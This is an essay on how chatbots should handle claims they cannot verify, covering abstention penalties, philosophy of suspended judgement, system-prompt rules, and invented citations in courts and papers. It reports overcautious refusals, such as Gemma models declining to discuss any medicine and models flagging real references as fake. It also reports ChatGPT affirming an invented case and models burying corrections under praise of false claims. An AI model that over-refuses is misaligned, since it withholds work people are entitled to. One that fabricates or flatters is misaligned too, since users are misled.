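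Some exams for people already penalise wrong answers, including India's JEE and, in earlier years, the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want the penalty stated in the instructions because students would reasonably object to one they hadn't been told about. They also argue that no single model can be best in general if the penalty is hidden, since one developer may have built a cautious model and another a bold one. If the penalty is stated, one model could be best at every penalty level. They accept that the ideal penalty would reflect the real harm of an error, but think this is impractical because the harm varies with the problem, the product and its users.

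*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), by contrast, did not disclose its penalty. It tested products that answer questions from a collection of documents and deducted four points for each wrong answer, which makes answering worthwhile at 80% confidence or more. This is closer to ordinary use, since users don't mention a penalty when they ask a question. But a low score under a hidden penalty may mean only that the developer had a different penalty in mind.

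More seriously, models often ignore a penalty they have been given. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models rarely abstained however large the stated penalty, so their scores became strongly negative. Their accuracy and stated confidence hardly changed either. On two sets of very hard questions, the models kept answering even when their stated confidence was too low to justify it. Instructing them to use that confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

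*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reviews other experiments of this kind. In one, leading models abstained more as the penalty grew, though not by the right amount. They did better when they only had to decide whether to abstain, or when they answered, estimated their confidence and worked out the expected score in separate steps. Kim and Jung found that an instruction to abstain affected models' abstention rate more than the size of the penalty did. Mohamadi and colleagues found that a single model trained to take account of the penalty responded to it only weakly, while separate models, each trained for one penalty, did well at high penalties, which suggests that one model may not be best at every target.

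A model can therefore give an accurate probability and still make the wrong choice. A simple remedy is to have the model report its probability and a separate program compare it with the thresholds. The review reports that scores in one of these tests, RiskEval, rose when the researchers applied a threshold to the models' stated confidence afterwards.

### Believing truths and avoiding errors

The rule takes *a* and *d* as given. Philosophers have long asked how much weight error deserves, though usually about what to believe rather than what to say.

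In *The Ethics of Belief*, Clifford describes a shipowner who suspects that his old ship is unsafe but talks himself out of his doubts instead of having it inspected. The ship sinks, killing everyone aboard. Clifford holds that the owner is guilty of their deaths, and that he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, because he had no right to his belief. Clifford concludes that "it is wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence."

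A chatbot that denies that the Corrick 5 exists merely because it hasn't heard of it is like the lucky shipowner. Clifford's principle applies to denials too, since "no such lamp exists" also needs evidence. Clifford allows us to believe what others tell us without checking it ourselves, if we have reason to think that they are honest, in a position to know, and careful in their judgement. He also thinks that we must often act on probabilities too weak to justify belief, partly because acting can produce better evidence. A chatbot can act on its probability of 0.9 by explaining how lamps of this sort usually open, without asserting that the Corrick exists.

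In *The Will To Believe*, James replies that knowing the truth and avoiding error are separate aims. Someone who cared only about avoiding error could succeed by believing nothing. James compares Clifford to a general who tells his soldiers to stay out of battle forever rather than risk a wound. Leaving a question open is also a decision, and it risks missing the truth.

James's argument permits guessing only when evidence cannot settle the choice, both options seem possible, the stakes are high and the choice cannot be avoided. The existence of a bicycle lamp rarely meets these conditions, because one can leave the question open until someone checks. But a user may have to make a choice that a chatbot can avoid. Even if the chatbot suspends judgement about the supplement and the blood-pressure tablets, the user still has to decide tonight whether to take them together.

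The scoring rule reflects both of James's aims, since the point for a right answer represents the value of truth and the penalties *a* and *d* represent the badness of error. If both penalties grow without limit, the thresholds approach 1 and 0 and the model suspends judgement on any claim it is not certain about, while with no penalties it always guesses.

Friedman considers suspension, the middle answer, an attitude of its own, as the juror example showed. In another of her examples, a person is so afraid of spiders that he refuses to form any belief about their eyesight. He is avoiding the subject rather than taking a position on it, so he has not suspended judgement. The Gemma models that refused to discuss any medicine, real or invented, behaved similarly, and no one could tell from their refusals whether a particular medicine existed.

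Friedman also allows that someone who suspends judgement may favour one side. In the lamp example, a model that suspends judgement at 0.9 still rates the lamp as probably real, but lacks enough evidence to assert that it is, given the consequences of an error.

In later work, Friedman argues that suspended judgement is a questioning attitude, so someone who suspends judgement on a question is inquiring into it. This fits a chatbot that goes on to search or tells the user what would settle the matter, but it fits less well with someone who has given up on learning whether it rained on a village in the year 900. *An Account of Suspended Judgment as Suspended Acceptance* (2026) questions a different assumption, shared by many of Friedman's critics, that suspending judgement is incompatible with belief.

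Under the scoring rule, a chatbot suspends judgement partly for practical reasons, and not all philosophers accept such reasons in matters of belief. Meylan, in *What do we do when we suspend judgement*, argues that they apply naturally if suspending is a mental action, since reasons to suspend are often about the consequences of an error. This is easier to argue for a chatbot's reply, because replying is plainly an action. The consequences of an error should affect whether the chatbot calls the Tarnwell real, but not whether it puts the probability at 0.9 or 0.5.

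### Should a model always suspend judgement?

One could argue that a model should suspend judgement on every claim it cannot verify. It would then always score 0, while a model that guesses badly scores lower.

One objection to suspending judgement is that it gives false balance to absurd claims. Suppose a user asks about Veldria, an invented European country of forty million people. The reply "I can't tell whether Veldria exists" is untrue, because the model has excellent evidence that it doesn't, and it suggests that the country might exist. The same problem arises when a worried patient asks about bixonimania and the model has found the inventor's own account of the hoax. The reply "I can't confirm that this disease exists" leaves out what the patient most needs to know, which is that the disease was made up.

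Always suspending judgement also hides what a model knows. If a chatbot answers "I can't tell" about the Eiffel Tower as well as the Corrick, users can't learn anything from the answer. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) measured both how often models abstain needlessly and how often they answer when they should abstain. Models had to choose the correct legal holding, a court's ruling on a point of law, from a list that sometimes didn't contain it. When it was missing, most models still chose one. Among the models that give a probability for each option, Jev did so least often, in 30.1% of cases, and GPT-6 Luna Decisions most often, in 60.8%. But Jev also abstained on 26.2% of the questions where the correct holding was on the list, while the ordinary language models in the test all did so on fewer than 8%. A lawyer using Jev would get fewer wrong citations but would more often have to look for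 a holding that was already on the list.

The best defence of always suspending judgement is that these objections assume the model knows how sure it should be. Kalai and colleagues reproduce results showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but not after the reinforcement learning that followed. Suppose, under the scoring used for the lamp, that a model gives each lamp in a group a 0.97 probability of being real, just above the threshold for accepting it. If that figure is right, accepting them earns 0.40 points per lamp on average. If only 85% of them are real, accepting them loses 2 points per lamp on average, and suspending judgement on all of them would have been better.

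This is a good reason to distrust a model's raw confidence, but not to ignore it. Testers can check how often claims that a model rates at 0.97 are true, and raise the threshold if the share is too low. Even badly calibrated numbers can help if the model usually gives higher ones to real things than to invented things. In *Commit or Abstain?*, the probabilities separated questions with a correct holding from those without one fairly well, so a user could choose a threshold based on how much harm a wrong citation would do.

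## Wording the answer

A model that is right to suspend judgement can still mislead the user. Suppose a user asks a chatbot what a paper found. The chatbot doesn't recognise the title, and its probability that the paper exists is too low to accept that claim and too high to deny it. The table compares four possible replies.

| Wording | What the reader learns | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| "There is no such paper" | The speaker claims to have grounds for ruling the paper out | It is a denial, and false if the paper is real |
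| "I know of no such paper" | The speaker has no record of it | It can sound like a polite denial |
| "I cannot confirm it, and I would expect to know it if it existed" | The speaker has no record of it and thinks this counts against it | The speaker may know less about such papers than it thinks |
| "Assuming it exists, ..." | What follows depends on an assumption | The reader may forget the assumption and remember the details |

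When a model says "I know of no such paper", the strength of that evidence depends on how many papers of that kind it would recognise. The reply is strong evidence that a paper doesn't exist if the paper would be famous, weak evidence if it would be obscure, and no evidence if it would have come out after the training data end. The wording is the same in all three cases, so readers have to judge the strength of the evidence by their opinion of the speaker. In Gentner and Collins's experiment, a failure to remember counted for much more when it came from an expert. A user who thinks the chatbot is an expert on everything will probably take the reply as a denial that the paper exists.

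The third wording supplies the missing information, but it is in effect a qualified denial. A model should use it only where it has good reason to think it would know of the thing if it existed. For most new or obscure things, the honest wording is "I can't confirm it, and I wouldn't expect to know it if it existed." This gives readers no reason to change what they believed before they asked.

A model can write "assuming the paper exists" to help without claiming that the paper does or doesn't exist. But the phrase justifies only claims that follow from the assumption. For example, the model can reasonably write "Assuming the paper exists, its abstract is probably on the publisher's website." It would be inventing a finding if it wrote "Assuming the paper exists, it found that naps improve memory", because the paper's existence would not make that finding any more likely.

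Models rarely state their assumptions without being asked. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) included questions that didn't specify what they were about. An example would be "When did they sign the treaty?" when nobody has named a treaty. Models tried to answer 471 of these questions, and noted the gap or stated what they were assuming in only 27 (5.7%) of them.

### What "I don't know" implies

*Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, October 2026) gives some evidence of how models interpret "I don't know", though the study is mainly about Moore's paradox, named after the philosopher G. E. Moore. The sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, yet nobody can sensibly say it, because asserting something presents the speaker as believing it.

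The researchers gave 12 models a sentence spoken by someone called Robin, such as "I don't know whether the side gate is closed", and asked them to rate how likely she was to be in each of 12 situations. In three situations, Robin had no view because she had no evidence, had seen conflicting evidence or did not trust a sign. In six she believed the claim was false, and in three she believed it was true.

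Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 53% of its total rating to the three situations in which Robin had no view, 30% to the six in which she believed the claim false, and 17% to the rest. Qwen3.5-9B gave 68%, 7% and 25%. Rating every situation equally would have given 25%, 50% and 25%, so both models mostly took "I don't know" to mean that Robin had no view. But each divided that share almost evenly among having no evidence, having conflicting evidence and distrusting a sign, because "I don't know" did not show which of these applied. A person reading a chatbot's answer has the same difficulty, and it matters a good deal to them whether the model found nothing about a paper or found two pages that disagree.

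"The Corrick 5 lasts nine hours, but I can't tell whether it exists" is odd in somewhat the same way as the paradox, since it states the lamp's battery life and then doubts that there is a lamp. Zheng and colleagues found that the oddness mostly goes away when the speaker is only passing words on. When Robin read her sentence aloud from a worksheet before adding that she didn't believe it, models' acceptance rose by 53 percentage points if they reasoned first and 40 if they did not. The same change raised acceptance of an ordinary sentence by only 6 and 15 points. A chatbot can use this by naming the source, as in "The page you pasted gives a battery life of nine hours, but I can't tell whether the lamp exists."

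The study tested how models interpret a person talking about gates and doors. It did not test how people interpret a chatbot.

### How readers take corrections and hedges

*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) comes closer to that question. It put false statements from school and university subjects into requests for help in five languages. Some requests were from a student preparing for an exam who wanted search terms related to the statement, and others were from a professor who wanted academic papers. Seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, objected to the false statement in 65.3% of their replies to these requests.

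Many of the objections were hard to find. In 29.4% of all these replies, the model both objected and affirmed, usually affirming first. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this in 60.1% of its replies. The affirmations included praise such as "excellent and insightful", and an indirect objection could be as mild as "is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification". The replies averaged 46.7 lines, and the objection took up two or three of them. Models also objected less when the user attributed the statement to a textbook rather than a friend.

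The researchers then asked 300 people who spoke English, German or Chinese to rate the false statements before and after reading replies to them. Among English and German speakers, only replies that called the statement wrong outright, with no affirmation, reliably lowered belief in it. English speakers rated the false statements as inaccurate only 28.7% of the time after an indirect objection, and still only 46.7% of the time after an outright correction. The figures for German speakers were almost the same.

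Among Chinese speakers, by contrast, only replies that affirmed the statement first and then objected indirectly changed beliefs significantly. The reason isn't clear. The Chinese-speaking participants had more education, and each group was small, with 300 people spread over three languages and four kinds of reply. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that the best English wording will work as well in translation. The participants also thought they were choosing search terms, which may have made them less alert to errors, though someone who asks a chatbot for study materials is in a similar position.

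All the statements in the study were false, so a blunt correction was always right. A model that can't tell whether a claim is true shouldn't be blunt about the claim, but it can be just as blunt about its uncertainty. "I can't tell whether this paper exists" belongs in the first line, before any advice. It would probably be as easy to miss in the middle of a page of search tips as the study's corrections were.

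The researchers also tried starting each reply with "Wait a minute" and letting the model continue. This made the model object more often to false statements, but in some cases also to true ones.

Hedges can make people less likely to accept an AI's wrong claims if they are attached to those claims. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people worked with an AI partner and decided whether to accept what it told them. When hedges were placed on exactly the turns where the AI was wrong, acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of correct turns hardly changed. When the AI's own uncertainty determined where the hedges went, they fell on 29 wrong turns and 13 correct ones, and no difference was statistically significant. Acceptance of the hedged wrong turns still fell from 57% to 41%, so a larger study might have found an effect.

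Models' unprompted hedges are a weak guide to which answers are wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence*, 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, and unhedged ones 40.2%. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) found a clearer pattern in answers with a separate part for what the model itself knew, introduced by "as far as I know". When a Qwen model called itself confident or certain in that part, it was right 79.9% of the time, compared with 41.7% when it used "I believe" or "likely" and 28.3% when it used "not sure" or "possibly". But two thirds of its answers had no such word, and these were right 58.7% of the time, so a reader could not learn much from the absence of these words.

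Suspending judgement can also leave users less satisfied. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people each rate a series of 18 exchanges with an AI system, with no refusals, a few or many, depending on the group. Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, then with invented ones, and least with refusals, even though they rated the invented answers as less accurate than the correct ones. Refusing some questions didn't make the system's other answers seem more accurate. Giving a reason for a refusal, such as too little information or conflicting information, raised satisfaction when refusals were rare but not when they were frequent.

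The basic refusal in this experiment was "I'm unable to answer that question", which gives the user no next step. People might like a suspended answer better if it included a suggestion of where to look, but the experiment did not test this.

### What developers tell their models

Chatbot companies usually begin each conversation with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the user doesn't see. Anthropic is the only major AI company that publishes its chatbots' system prompts, according to the programmer Simon Willison in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (2026).

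Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (September 1, 2026) says that the model "neither confirms nor denies" claims about events after its June 2026 knowledge cutoff that it can't verify without search. If the model states a web address, figure, name or other specific fact that it can't verify, it should point this out. If it has no real basis for one, it "says it doesn't know rather than guessing". The model may therefore repeat a half-remembered figure with a warning, but it shouldn't make up a battery life for the Corrick.

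The rule about later events is older than this prompt. In its 2025 prompts, Anthropic told its Claude 4 models neither to agree with nor to deny claims about events after January 2025. Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026) gives the April 2026 wording for Claude Opus 4.7, which covers events that "occurred or might have occurred" after the cutoff and has the model explicitly tell the user that it often can't know either way. The words "might have" are useful because a model that doesn't recognise an event usually can't tell when it happened. By November, Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026) had a shorter version for the same model, which includes "neither confirms nor denies" and has the model mention its cutoff only when relevant. Neither this version nor the November prompt for Opus 5 has Fable 5.1's sentence about guessing.

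For one event, Anthropic gave Opus 5 an answer instead of leaving it to suspend judgement. On June 12, 2026, the company suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to comply with American export controls, and it restored access on July 1. Because Opus 5's reliable knowledge ends in May, Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) supplies the dates and instructs the model to confirm the suspension if asked, adding that "it doesn't deny the suspension happened". The notice was in the prompt by August 9, when Willison (2026) quoted it on his weblog, and remained there in November.

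The general rule should already have prevented a denial. Anthropic may have doubted that the rule was enough, or it may have wanted its chatbot to answer questions about its own products properly. A notice like this lets the model correctly accept a claim on which it would otherwise suspend judgement. But somebody has to foresee the question, and nobody will write a notice about the Tarnwell 3.

These prompts are only part of what Anthropic's models receive. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, for current models the company publishes one version, which it uses in some chats with web search off, and it uses other versions when search is on. Willison (2026) asked Fable 5.1 about a feature missing from the published prompt, and the model described further blocks of instructions, including some on web search (*Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*). Those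 blocks may include instructions for what to say when a search finds nothing.

The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document from May 2024 about how the company's models should behave, ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. If the Tarnwell 3 lamp is real, "I don't think there is a Tarnwell 3" is a hedged wrong answer, which ranks below no answer. "I know of no Tarnwell 3" is harder to rank. Taken literally, it is no answer, but if a reader takes it as a denial, it is a hedged wrong answer.

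### When neither confirming nor denying is wrong

Some claims about recent events are false whatever has happened since the cutoff, and a model should deny them. For example, a user might say that mathematicians found the largest prime number last month. Euclid proved that there is no largest prime, so no news could make this true. Or a user might mention last month's election in Veldria, the invented European country. The election would be too recent to appear in the model's training data, but a real European country would appear there.

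Anthropic's rule, read closely, allows this. It applies to claims that the model can't verify without search, and a model doesn't need search to reject a claim that there is a largest prime. But a model might wrongly go by the date alone and suspend judgement on anything that supposedly happened after its cutoff.

The opposite policy, denying whatever sounds absurd, would be worse. The capture of Nicolás Maduro sounded unlikely, and the news that an AI company had withdrawn its best models three days after releasing them might also have sounded unlikely, but both happened. A better test is how much would have to have changed since the cutoff for the claim to be true. Maduro's capture would take only one operation. For Veldria to exist, the history and geography of Europe would have to be different, and for there to be a largest prime, a proof more than two thousand years old would have to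 be wrong. The model should deny a claim only when it knows something that rules the claim out and that recent events could not have changed.

A model should also follow the rule without repeating its wording. Officials say "I can neither confirm nor deny that" when they know the answer and won't give it, so a user who reads this about a lamp may reasonably suspect the chatbot is hiding something. "I can't tell" is shorter and doesn't give that impression.

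### A template

A suspended answer can have four parts:

1. What I know about the thing or its surroundings.
2. Whether I would expect to know more if it were real.
3. What would settle the question.
4. What I can say if it is real.

Take the user who asks whether the Tarnwell 3 is bright enough for unlit roads. A chatbot without a search tool could reply:

> I can't tell whether there is a Tarnwell 3. I know of the Tarnwell 2, but I wouldn't expect to know about a lamp that came out in the last few months. The maker's website should list it if it exists. If you have the lamp, the box should list its brightness in lumens. For unlit roads, you'll want at least several hundred.

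The parts don't have to follow the order of the list. This reply opens by suspending judgement, so that a user who reads only the first line still sees it. In the second sentence, the chatbot tells the user that the missing record means very little, which "I know of no such lamp" would not have made clear. In the last two sentences, it uses general facts about bicycle lamps to answer as much of the original question as it can.

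You can check such a reply by reading it twice, first supposing that the lamp is real and then that it isn't. Every sentence should be true both times. "No, it isn't bright enough" fails if the lamp isn't real, because it presupposes a lamp, and "You probably mean the Tarnwell 2" fails if the lamp is real. The mention of the Tarnwell 2 needs a separate check, because Jung and Gonen found that models sometimes add false details about related things while declining to answer.

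Filling in the second part of the template can also show that suspending judgement is the wrong answer. If the user had asked about Veldria, the chatbot would have had to write that it would certainly know of such a country, so it should say that there isn't one.

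## Fake and real citations

A reference to a paper or a court case gives a specific place to look, whereas a bicycle lamp could be on sale anywhere. If the reference is to volume 14, issue 2, pages 88–101 of a journal, the publisher's list for that issue shows whether the article is in it. A model that can search will therefore have good grounds for a denial more often with citations than with most other things. It can still wrongly deny a real source, because no register covers every paper, book or judgment, and a reference with the wrong page number may still refer to something real.

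### What the registers cover and miss

Publishers give many articles a digital object identifier (DOI), a permanent code that a central website turns into a link. Courts, libraries and archives keep their own registers.

| Register | What it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| DOI records | Articles, books and data sets whose publishers registered a code | Many older articles, reports, small journals and conference papers |
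| Court dockets | The cases filed in one court, including those without a published judgment | Other courts, sealed cases, and often the years before the court's electronic system |
| Law reports | Judgments that editors chose to publish, by volume and page | Most rulings of lower courts |
| Library catalogues | Books and journals that the libraries hold | Many self-published books, and usually the separate articles in a journal |
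| Preprint servers | Papers on that server | Papers on other servers or only in journals |
| Archive catalogues | Collections, boxes and folders | Many of the letters and reports inside them, most of which nobody has scanned |

The gaps are large even in well-indexed fields. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) describes a test of programs that check references. The test uses 1,036 real references, nearly all to papers from five big AI conferences, and only 46% of the references had a DOI. A search of Crossref, a large DOI agency, also misses DOIs from other agencies, including the one that the preprint server arXiv uses.

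Under the earlier rule about complete sources, a court's docket can refute the claim that the court heard a certain case in 2019. A law report can refute only the claim that the judgment appears at a certain volume and page.

### Invented citations in court

In 2023, lawyers for Roberto Mata, who was suing the airline Avianca, cited several judgments that ChatGPT had invented. One was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly a 2019 decision of the federal appeals court in Atlanta. When one of the lawyers asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case, it replied that it was.

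The judge, Kevin Castel, had the citation checked. Its docket number belonged to a different case, and its volume and page led to another court's judgment. The two main legal databases had no case called Varghese. The appeals court's clerk found no party of that name since 2010, when the court's electronic system began. That search made it safe to deny that the case existed, because the system's records were complete for a period that included 2019, the year in the citation. Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

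Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of such decisions. It contained 712 in December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The legal technology company Vaquill reports that it contained 2,184 by October 10, 2026, including 1,492 from the United States. Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that he generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. The count therefore leaves out fake citations that no court noticed, and it can rise because judges check more often.

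Products that search legal databases before answering make mistakes too. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17–33% in leading products of this kind. Those rates also include answers that cite a real case for a claim it does not support.

### Invented references in papers

Invented references in papers are harder to count, because a work that no database contains may be real but obscure. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for the titles of 111 million references from four collections of papers. Their first search matched 95.1%, leaving more than five million unmatched. They then set aside references to non-academic sources, repaired garbled titles and searched Google Scholar.

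Among the remaining references, they treated the share that had gone unmatched before chatbots became common as ordinary error and counted only the rise above it as invented. They estimated 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming the trend up to August continued. By August, the estimated rate was 0.39% of references on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, a server for social science and law. The method can estimate a total without showing which references are fake.

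Other audits found increases too. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) summarises an audit by Topaz and colleagues in The Lancet, which found fabricated references in one in 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023 and one in 277 in early 2026. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with invented references at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent conference. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) reports that about one in twenty papers at two leading computing conferences in 2025 had at least two references that were probably invented. That count includes works that don't exist and works with a largely wrong list of authors, but not wrong years or venues.

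Reviewers miss most of these references. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 biology preprints that had unmatched references with their published journal versions, and estimated that 85.3% of the invented references remained. Authors often don't check references either. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, reports that 41.5% of researchers surveyed for *GhostCite* (2026) admitted copying ready-made reference entries without checking them.

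### Asking for evidence of a false claim

The request "Find references supporting the claim that chloroquine can cure coronavirus" assumes that such support exists. *HALOGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, January 2025) tested 14 models on 1,780 requests of this kind, all for false or misleading claims. The right response was to decline. When a model supplied references, the researchers looked up each title in Semantic Scholar, a large index of papers. The table gives percentages for some of the models.

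| Model | Requests for which it supplied references | Supplied titles not in the index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 48 | 33 |
| GPT-3.5 | 67 | 62 |
| Llama 3 70B | 73 | 56 |
| OLMo 7B | 95 | 75 |
| Alpaca 7B | 3 | 72 |

GPT-4 did far better on another task in the same test, which asked about famous meetings between people whose lives never overlapped. It accepted almost none of the 1,500 invented meetings. Two people's birth and death dates are enough to rule out a meeting, but papers supporting a false claim sometimes exist.

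The last column is only a rough measure of invented citations. Some titles missing from Semantic Scholar may be real. A real title also counts as correct even if the paper found that chloroquine does not work. Ravichander and colleagues left this kind of error to later research.

These models are old, and many current products search before they cite. Search alone does not remove the problem. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that systems with search fabricated 3–13% of the web addresses they cited. Specialised tools for finding papers do better because they don't rely on the model to get the reference right. In one design Tay describes, the tool labels each paper it retrieves and the model cites papers by label. An ordinary program then rejects any label the tool didn't assign and fills in the title and authors from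 the index. In a small test of two such tools, Tay found no invented papers among 100 references.

### Real references marked as fake

The checking service that Tay used marked seven of those 100 references as highly suspicious, but all seven were real. Some had no DOI, some had a wrong author or year, and one was missing a word from its title.

Kim and colleagues measured this kind of false denial on a larger scale. They asked models to judge each reference in a mix of real and faulty ones. The faulty references included both invented papers and real papers with wrong details. All but the last model in the table worked from memory. The figures are percentages.

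| Model | Faulty references flagged | Real references flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6 | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6 | 15.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.7 | 22.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7 | 41.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1 | 70.2 |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 96.7 | 47.8 |

Even a fairly low rate of false flags produces many false flags when most references are real. If 20 of 1,000 references were faulty, Opus 4.7 would flag 18 of those and 151 real ones, so about nine in ten of its flags would be wrong.

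Most models did worse on papers published after their training cutoff. GPT-5.1 flagged 75.9% of real references from 2024 and 2025 as fake. Reminding models of their cutoff reduced these errors, mainly by making them abstain. Kim and colleagues treat the reminder as a partial remedy, but suspending judgement is the right answer for a paper that a model could not have read about.

With database searches, GPT-5.1 caught more faulty references but also flagged slightly more real ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 became more than three times as likely to flag a real reference when it could search. The models tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match, although each database lacks many real papers that another contains. Kim and colleagues got much better results from a two-step system, in which a conventional program sorted references into verified, faulty and uncertain, and a model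 examined only the uncertain ones. With Sonnet 4.6 as the model, the system flagged 99.0% of the faulty references and 3.7% of the real ones. They had developed the program alongside the test, so it would probably do less well elsewhere.

Dedicated checking tools have the same weakness. Badalova and Mayr tested five on 104 references, of which 71 were sound. The most cautious tool wrongly flagged 20 of the 71 and missed 15 of the 33 problem references. RefChecker, which Russinovich and colleagues built, missed only one problem reference but flagged 36 sound ones.

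A checker's mistakes can also turn into a striking statistic. İlter (2026), in *The 17% Gap*, reported that 17.0% of 5,514 references in surveys of AI research were "phantoms" that led to no digital object. But 78.5% of those phantoms were, by the paper's own account, real papers whose references had become garbled when software extracted them from PDF files. Only 48 references, or 0.9% of the total, were classed as pure inventions, and that class meant only that no title in the databases was similar. A later version of the paper has the title *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*

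### What a flag can cost an author

In May 2026, arXiv made clear that authors face a one-year ban if a paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a model's output. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, gave invented references as one example, according to 404 Media. He added that after the ban, arXiv will accept an author's papers only once a peer-reviewed venue has accepted them. The server's scientific director described a milder rule to CERN Courier (2026), in which the peer-review requirement applies in some cases and usually ends after three peer-reviewed papers.

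In 2026, ACL, a language-technology conference, rejected more than 100 papers it had already accepted, after its own experts confirmed that references in them did not exist. ICLR, a machine-learning conference, found that its citation checker had "a significant false positive rate", flagging, for example, papers whose foreign titles the authors had translated into English. At least three people therefore looked at each flagged paper before any rejection, and authors could appeal. NeurIPS, another large conference, makes authors responsible for verifying their citations.

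The rule at EMNLP, a third language-technology conference, is worded less carefully. According to GPTZero, the company that supplies its checker, senior reviewers examine each flagged reference, and the conference may reject a paper with "any unverifiable reference" and bar its authors from submitting in 2026 and 2027. But a reference that nobody can verify may still be real, such as one to a pamphlet that survives in a single library. A rule against only those references that reviewers have shown to be false would not punish someone for citing such a pamphlet.

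### Librarians and archivists

In May 2025, the Chicago Sun-Times printed a summer reading list in which most of the books did not exist, including *Tidewater Dreams*, supposedly a new novel by Isabel Allende. A reader who asked a library for it had good reason to think it was real, but the librarian had better reason to deny that it existed. Publishers' lists and library catalogues would almost certainly include a new novel by such a famous writer.

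In late 2025, the International Committee of the Red Cross warned in a notice that AI tools were producing references to archive documents that do not exist, sometimes with invented catalogue numbers. It said a reference could also be untraceable because the citation was incomplete or the document was in another institution, and assured readers that a failed search did not mean the organisation was withholding something.

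Sarah Falls of the Library of Virginia told Scientific American that an estimated 15% of her library's emailed reference questions came from ChatGPT. She said it is much harder to prove that a unique record does not exist. Unlike a novel with thousands of copies, a letter may be in a single folder that the catalogue describes only as "correspondence, 1921–1924".

Librarians have also described users who trusted a chatbot over a librarian who told them a book or record didn't exist. A librarian who says "I searched the publisher's list and the national library's catalogue" at least gives such a user something to check. A chatbot that says a reference doesn't exist should also name the registers it searched, which it can do truthfully only if it has run a search.

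### Checking one reference

Suppose a user asks about this reference, which is made up, as is the journal:

> Hale, R. and Orrin, T. (2019). Bicycle lamp glare and drivers' reaction times. *Journal of Road Lighting*, 14(2), 88–101.

The user also gives a DOI. A model with a search tool could check the reference in four steps.

1. **Identifier.** The DOI leads to an article about road salt. The code is wrong, but someone may have copied it from the next line of a list. If it had led nowhere, part of it might have been missing. Among the dead codes that İlter counted as phantoms, 29 were arXiv codes cut off partway through.
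2. **Journal and volume.** The publisher's contents list has one article on pages 79–95 and the next on pages 96–110. The reference is therefore wrong as written, though the paper may have appeared in another issue.
3. **Author's list.** Hale is a real researcher who has written about lamps, but her own list of publications does not include this paper. That counts for much more if she updated the list this year than if it ends in 2017. Her being real is weak evidence for the paper, because models often attach well-known names to invented work. In Zhao and colleagues' data, the real researchers named in invented references had published 68.8% more than those in comparable real ones.
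4. **Title search.** The model searches several indexes for the exact title, then for its most distinctive words. It should look for the paper itself or the publisher's page, since Google Scholar now has entries for invented works that appear only in other papers' reference lists.

If the last search finds nothing, the paper is probably a complete invention. If it instead finds "Glare from Bicycle Lamps and Drivers' Reaction Times", which Hale published alone in another journal in 2018, the paper is real and the reference has wrong details. Telling the user that the paper doesn't exist would then be a false denial. The number of errors is a clue to how they arose. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) describes Ansari's analysis of 100 hallucinated references in conference papers. Sixty-six were complete fabrications, and all 100 had several wrong details,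 so a reference whose only error is the year looks more like a human slip.

The paper might also be real and correctly cited but not support the user's claim. If the user believes that Hale found slower reactions but she actually found no difference, the reference will match the record in every register, and only reading the paper will reveal the problem. A genuine record also doesn't make a paper's contents true, as the preprints behind bixonimania showed.

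### When "it does not exist" is justified

When a title search finds nothing, the chance that the reference is real depends on where it came from. Suppose the search finds 95% of real papers and no invented ones. If 20 of 1,000 references from published papers are invented, the search will fail to find those 20 as well as 49 real papers, so a missing reference is still probably real (71%). If half of 1,000 references from a chatbot without search are invented, the search will fail to find those 500 as well as 25 real papers, so only 5% of the missing references are real. Experiments that Zhao and colleagues cite found that between 19.9% and 91.4% of model-written references were invented, so it is useful to ask the user, "Where did you find this?"

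Under the scoring used for the lamp, denying a claim is reasonable when its probability is below 0.2, so a model could deny the chatbot's reference after one good search. A conference that might reject a paper should demand much more evidence, because a false denial would seriously harm the author.

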